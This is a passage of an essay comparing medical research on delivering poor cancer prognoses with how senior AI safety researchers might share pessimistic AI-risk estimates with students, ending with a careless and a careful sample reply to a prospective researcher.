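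He shares his knowledge (K) only after that. He warns her that bad news is coming, uses plain words, and gives the facts in small pieces, checking that she has understood each one. Baile and colleagues advise against excessive bluntness and against saying that nothing more can be done, since a doctor can still relieve pain when he can't cure. Fifth, he responds to her emotions (E), working out what she is feeling and why, and showing that he has understood before going on. The last step is strategy and summary (S), in which he asks whether she is ready to discuss a plan.

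CancerNetwork reports that Buckman told a meeting of cancer doctors that the point was to separate the messenger from the message, so that the doctor can support the patient despite the bad news.

Doctors and students who learned the protocol said they felt more confident, but that doesn't show that their patients did better. Baile and a colleague wrote in The ASCO Post's *Breaking Bad News Badly Can Add to Upset* that delivering a poor prognosis badly adds to the distress it causes. In *Docs promote a better way to deliver bad news*, Baile warned that sugarcoating may work in the short run but can later make patients feel that the doctor wasn't truthful. These are experienced doctors' opinions, which are weaker evidence than studies of patients.

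### What a poor prognosis does to patients

In 2015, Andrea Enzinger and colleagues published one of the largest such studies. They interviewed 590 Americans whose cancer had spread and worsened despite chemotherapy. Of these patients, 71% wanted their doctor to tell them how long they had left, but only 17.6% remembered a doctor giving an estimate. About half were willing to guess their own life expectancy. The median guess was 12 months among those who remembered an estimate and 48 months among those who did not. The actual median survival was 5.4 months.

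Patients who had heard an estimate were sadder than the others by 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. After Enzinger and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age, type of cancer and how ill the patients were, the gap shrank to 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. They found no clear difference in anxiety or in how much patients trusted and respected their doctors.

This doesn't prove that the estimates were harmless. For major depression, the 95% confidence interval on the odds ratio ran from 0.83 to 4.14, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds about four times as high. Patients may also have heard an estimate because they asked for one, or because their doctors thought they could cope.

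In *Impact of Prognostic Discussions on the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Fenton, Duberstein and colleagues (2018) recorded visits by 265 patients with advanced cancer to 38 oncologists and counted statements about prognosis, so they did not have to rely on patients' memories. Three months later, patients who had heard much more about their prognosis felt slightly closer to their oncologist than before, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their confidence in getting information and attention from their doctors did not really change. However, 45 of the 265 patients had died by then, and most visits had included little talk of prognosis.

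Fenton and colleagues also describe less comfortable findings. Patients who watched videos of doctors giving identical treatment information rated the doctor who framed it more optimistically as more compassionate and trustworthy. In a randomized trial, doctors, most of them still in training, took a course in talking about the end of life. Compared with other doctors' patients, their patients rated their doctors' communication no better and had more symptoms of depression.

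Newer trials have mostly found no difference, but they are weak tests. Prigerson, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Giving information strategically and transparently*, randomly assigned patients to oncologists who either had or hadn't learned to say plainly that the cancer was incurable and that the patient probably had months to live. Anxiety, depression and trust changed by similar amounts in both groups. But only 24 patients completed the trial, so it could reliably detect only a huge difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. A trial with 171 patients, reported in *Communication with patients with limited prognosis*, tested a series of structured conversations and also found no effect on distress, mood or quality of life. Prognosis rarely came up in those conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of disclosing it.

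van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, reviewed 18 studies, including Enzinger's and Fenton's. They found no sign that disclosure damaged patients' relationships with their doctors, but the results on emotions were mixed. Frank talk therefore doesn't seem to cost a doctor much trust in an established relationship. It is less certain that it leaves patients no more distressed.

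### Where a student differs from a patient

Oncologists have better grounds for a forecast than AI safety researchers do, because they can learn from thousands of earlier patients, while there are no past cases of superintelligent AI to learn from. Prigerson and colleagues report that when patients were within 9 to 12 months of death, oncologists' estimates were too short by an average of 0.2 months. A student therefore has more reason than a patient to question a forecast, and a senior researcher has more reason than an oncologist to explain how uncertain it is. Etkind, Weetman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*, warn that when doctors don't discuss uncertainty properly, patients and families can become distressed and find it harder to make decisions.

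A doctor can also ask each patient how much they want to know, but the writer of a public post can't ask each reader. In Enzinger's study, 29% of patients did not say they wanted an estimate. The invitation step works in a supervisor's office, but online the nearest equivalent is a clear title and a warning before the number.

Medicine and AI safety research differ most in what counts as a good result. In Enzinger's study, patients who expected to live a year longer were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer treatment that prolonged life over care that kept them comfortable. Doctors count it as a benefit when a realistic prognosis leads a dying patient to give up harsh treatment that won't save her. The equivalent for a junior researcher is leaving the field, which is one of the harms that critics of pessimism allege. The medical studies suggest that a senior researcher's honesty probably won't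 make his students distrust him, but they don't show that his students will keep working.

### Reasons, and what would change the speaker's mind

Several critics of the April 2022 post wanted Yudkowsky to explain why his estimate was so high, and Barnett and colleagues later complained that his book made no testable predictions. Both complaints suggest that senior researchers who give an estimate should also give their main reasons and say what evidence would change their minds. The main effect would be to reduce deference, because students can look for faults in a reason but can only accept or reject a bare number. Researchers could do this without being less candid, though it takes time, and some experts can't fully put their reasons into words.

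The evidence that giving reasons helps is anecdotal but encouraging. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" was as grim as anything he had written, but it listed his reasons, so two people could compare their objections point by point. One reader expected it to present new and deeper obstacles to alignment, found none, and became less worried. Repeating the conclusion that everyone was going to die would be unlikely to have had that effect.

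A speaker who says what would change his mind can also check his own estimate. Suppose a researcher's P(doom) is 95% and he says a certain experimental result would lower it to 70%. He can't consistently think that result more than about 17% likely, because a 17% chance of the result, times the 30% chance of survival if it occurs, already accounts for his whole 5% chance of survival. If he realizes that he considers the result 30% likely, his P(doom) should be at most 91%. If he can't think of any result that would change his estimate much, the student should know that before she adopts it.

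### Keeping insults and other people's estimates in view

Readers who objected to Yudkowsky's insults more than to his pessimism wanted him to give the same estimate without the contempt. Buckman's advice about messengers is similar. A senior researcher who follows it can still say that a method will fail on a superintelligent system, and why, without calling the people working on it fakers or telling a student that she would already have solved the problem if she were any good. The proposal is meant to reduce self-censorship and the loss of people who decide they aren't talented enough.

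Holding back emotion can make researchers less candid. One commenter who blamed Yudkowsky for the hostile mood on LessWrong still thought it fair for him to be angry at times, arguing that someone who controls his feelings too tightly may fail to convey how bad he thinks things are. But researchers can say that they are frightened or angry without insulting anyone.

An Italian experiment in van der Velden and colleagues' review comes close to testing this. Danzi and colleagues showed 60 healthy women a video of a doctor telling a patient that her cancer was incurable. In one version, the doctor added supportive remarks. The women who saw that version rated the doctor as more supportive and empathetic, and they remembered about as much of what the patient was told as the other women did, so the support apparently didn't obscure the facts. However, the women were only imagining the diagnosis,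 and the doctor in the other version left out the supportive remarks but wasn't contemptuous.

Another proposal is to report other experts' estimates alongside one's own. Christiano and Bensinger both did a version of this in April 2022 when they told readers that most people in the field were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Including other estimates makes the speaker's account more complete, counters deference, and may reduce despair. A pessimist might object that this lends credibility to people he considers wrong, but he can avoid that by explaining why their arguments don't persuade him.

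Medical research only partly supports this. Van der Velden and colleagues found that patients understood their prognosis better when doctors described several scenarios, such as a best case and a worst case. Those scenarios reflect real differences in how long similar patients live. But when one expert says 95% and another says 20%, they disagree about a single future, and at least one of them is badly wrong. A student who hears both numbers still has to decide whom to believe, so she also needs the experts' reasons.

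### Something useful to do

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pairs a grim estimate with a search for work that might help. The idea came out of a conversation about Yudkowsky's post, when Eli Rose mentioned "playing to your outs", a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit her losses instead usually loses slowly.

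Ladish recommended the same strategy as Yudkowsky, maximizing the log odds of survival, and disagreed only about the attitude to take. He found talk of "dying" demotivating and wanted to keep hoping for a wonderful future while facing the odds, so his proposal doesn't require researchers to be any less candid. It addresses despair and, because it directs people to useful work, it also addresses the problem of people leaving the field.

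Ladish wrote in the comments that at the time he knew of no outs, or ways to win, but was working on things an out might require. He thought it legitimate to choose one necessary part of a plan and work on it, even if the other parts would probably fail. Such work can still improve the odds. Suppose humanity survives only if somebody finds a workable alignment method, the leading company uses it and governments allow enough time. If each has an independent 37% chance, the chance of survival is about 5%. A researcher who raises the first to 50% raises the chance of survival to almost 7%, even if the other two don't change.

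Commenters worried that people would think they had found an out when they hadn't. One wanted every reader to imagine somebody screaming at them that they would never know all their outs. Another pictured a hundred people each playing to different outs and getting in one another's way. A third said that if things may turn out less bad than they look, ordinary sensible work is usually better than a long shot. These objections suggest that the proposal is riskier for someone tempted by desperate gambles. Ladish replied briefly that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and won't work.

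Ladish thought that too few people were trying to make good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt the researcher's motivation. This is a second-hand account of one person, but it suggests that even established researchers can become discouraged. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was the wrong framing for him, but only somewhat confident that his own framing was useful for him and people like him. He wasn't very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's for everyone.

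A senior researcher can use the proposal without the card game by naming a project he would like someone to try and explaining what it would contribute if it worked. The advice has to be sincere. If he can't think of a useful project, he should say so and suggest someone who can.

### Different attitudes for different people

In April 2022, Bensinger advised readers to try several attitudes to bad odds and keep whichever worked. He mentioned two older, contradictory pieces of LessWrong advice, one to stop letting your mood track how grim the world is and the other to feel the emotions that match reality. He thought each was good for some people but risky if they took it too far, and he told readers to be picky about advice because they were best placed to become experts on themselves.

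This proposal addresses despair without making anyone less candid, as long as people choose only how they feel. It becomes self-deception if someone tries several estimates and keeps the most cheerful. The evidence for the proposal is that the April post brought one reader to tears and left another calmer. These different reactions are a good reason for supervisors not to assume that what motivates them will motivate their students.

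In late 2025, at the request of fellow LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold, Yudkowsky described how he copes in a LessWrong post titled *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He gives three methods. He refuses to become the character who goes mad as the world ends, because he finds that story boringly predictable. He remembers that the end of the world isn't about him. And he simply decides to stay sane, by not telling himself that he will fall apart under future stress.

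He expected almost nobody to be able to copy these methods and told readers to find their own. Arnold replied that variations on the advice had helped him be less melodramatic. Another commenter thought that staying sane also requires knowing what to do, since someone who had hoped to leave a lasting mark needs a new purpose if she believes the world won't last. The only plan anyone offered in reply was to stay still and die quietly, which that person considered better than going crazy.

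Yudkowsky called sanity a matter of skill, which a struggling student could easily hear as blame. He tried to prevent that by adding that calling something a skill doesn't mean a person has it or should feel bad about lacking it, and that some problems need medication. His third method contains a useful warning for supervisors. If people break down partly because they expect to, he was right to worry about repeating that a breakdown is natural. A supervisor can say that some people find the subject distressing and that help is available, without predicting that the student will be distressed.

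### Asking for disagreement

In the discussion of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky said that people who disagreed with him should speak up. One commenter replied with advice from a book about preventing disasters. The book says that leaders who merely encourage criticism often don't receive any. It recommends that they admit their own mistakes, schedule regular talks so that junior people don't have to initiate them, and accept that some of the criticism will be poor. It also suggests asking an outsider to hold informal talks, because workers sometimes tell an outsider things they wouldn't tell their boss.

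The book advises against anonymous surveys, since a leader who uses one implies that speaking openly isn't safe. The commenter disagreed, believing that speaking openly is often unsafe in effective altruism circles. For a student who needs a reference, an anonymous channel is probably better than none.

Someone else proposed a thread for "dumb" solutions, where people who think their ideas are stupid could post them. One contributor objected that calling ideas dumb teaches people not to take their own thinking seriously. The proposer answered that people who doubt their ideas won't post anywhere without such an explicit invitation.

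These proposals address self-censorship and deference, and they increase candour because more people speak. The discussion itself provides a little evidence. When Yudkowsky asked the graduate student why he had kept his list of disagreements private, the student gave six frank reasons, including anger at Yudkowsky. But by then Christiano had spoken and the student had decided to speak too. A leader who asks before anyone else has spoken would learn more.

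### Support from someone other than the supervisor

A LessWrong post written after the Hugging Face break-in called for systematic psychological help for people in AI safety. The proposal addresses despair, but also the author's worry that frightened people without support might do something destructive out of desperation. Many fellowships now have a community health manager, but the author says these managers aren't counsellors and most only have time to react when something goes wrong.

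A reader objected to the post listing mental health support next to career coaching. The reader cited a criticism in *Asterisk* magazine that people in the rationalist community around LessWrong often rely on the same group for research and emotional support, and called this "a recipe for a cult". The reader added that independent support might give the field less control over its researchers, but that their health matters more than control.

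The objection is strong even in a healthy organization. A student who tells her supervisor she can't sleep is telling the person who will write her reference. If she also doubts his forecast, he may treat her doubt as a symptom of distress, or she may hide it to keep his support. She would be better off talking to a counsellor who doesn't report to him and has no stake in whether she stays.

Another reader pointed out that good psychological advice depends partly on the forecast. Someone who expects powerful AI in two years might reasonably accept a pace of work that would be ruinous over twenty. A counsellor who shares the supervisor's forecast may therefore pass it on along with the advice, while one who finds the subject absurd may make the student feel worse. The best counsellor is probably an outsider who will take the fear seriously without having to agree with it. This kind of support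 doesn't require senior researchers to be less candid, but nobody seems to have tested whether it protects the wellbeing of people in AI safety or helps them keep working.

### Two replies to the same student

Suppose a student writes to a senior researcher whose P(doom) is 95% and asks whether she should enter the field. Here is a careless reply:

> I'm at 95% doom, and I don't see how anyone who has looked at the problem properly could be much lower. Most of the field is busywork. The people who can do real alignment research generally don't need to ask. You're welcome to come, but I wouldn't expect it to change anything.

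Here is a more careful one:

> My view of the odds is grim, and if you'd rather not hear it yet, you can skip to "I think the work is worth trying." I think there's a 95% chance that AI kills everyone or does something about as bad, mainly because we have to align the first system capable of killing us without a chance to learn from failure, and I don't know a method I'd trust to do that. If someone found a way to catch AI systems deceiving us, and it kept working as they got smarter, I'd come down to about 80%. I give that one chance in ten. Plenty of well-informed people disagree with me. At a summit for people working on these risks in February, the median answer to a similar question was 25%. I'd suggest reading Paul Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky before you adopt my number. I think the work is worth trying. I'd like more people to test methods for catching deception. I expect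 most other current approaches to fail on much smarter systems, and if you're considering one, I'll tell you why. I can't tell yet whether you'd be good at this, so I'd suggest spending a few weeks on a small project before you give anything up for it. I'd also keep another option open, because the fellowships turn away most applicants. I'd like to know which part of this you find least convincing. If the subject starts to weigh on you, it may help to talk to someone who won't be judging your work, and I can give you some names.

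| Choice | Careless reply | Careful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 95% | 95%, unchanged |
| Whether she hears it | No choice | She can skip it |
| Reasons | None | His main reason, and a result that would change his mind |
| Other experts | Not serious | A lower median and a critic to read |
| Current research | "Busywork" | Expected to fail, with an offer to explain |
| Her ability | Doubtful because she asked | Unknown until she tries |
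| What to do | Nothing in particular | A small project and a second option |
| Disagreement | Foolish | Requested |
| Support | Not mentioned | Someone other than him |

In the careful reply, the researcher gives the same odds and is still pessimistic about most of the field's research. He leaves out the claim that nobody who has looked at the problem properly could be much less worried, which Christiano's estimate contradicts. He also leaves out the claim that talented people don't need to ask, for which he had no evidence.

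The student may still misunderstand the researcher. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* (Dong, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies with 1,780 patients and found that most attempts to improve patients' understanding of their prognosis had failed, but rated ten of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Prigerson and colleagues taught oncologists to end by asking patients to explain in their own words what they had heard. The researcher could do the same on a call with the student a week later. If she says he thinks nothing can help, as the MIT student concluded from Yudkowsky's post, he can correct her before she makes up her mind.
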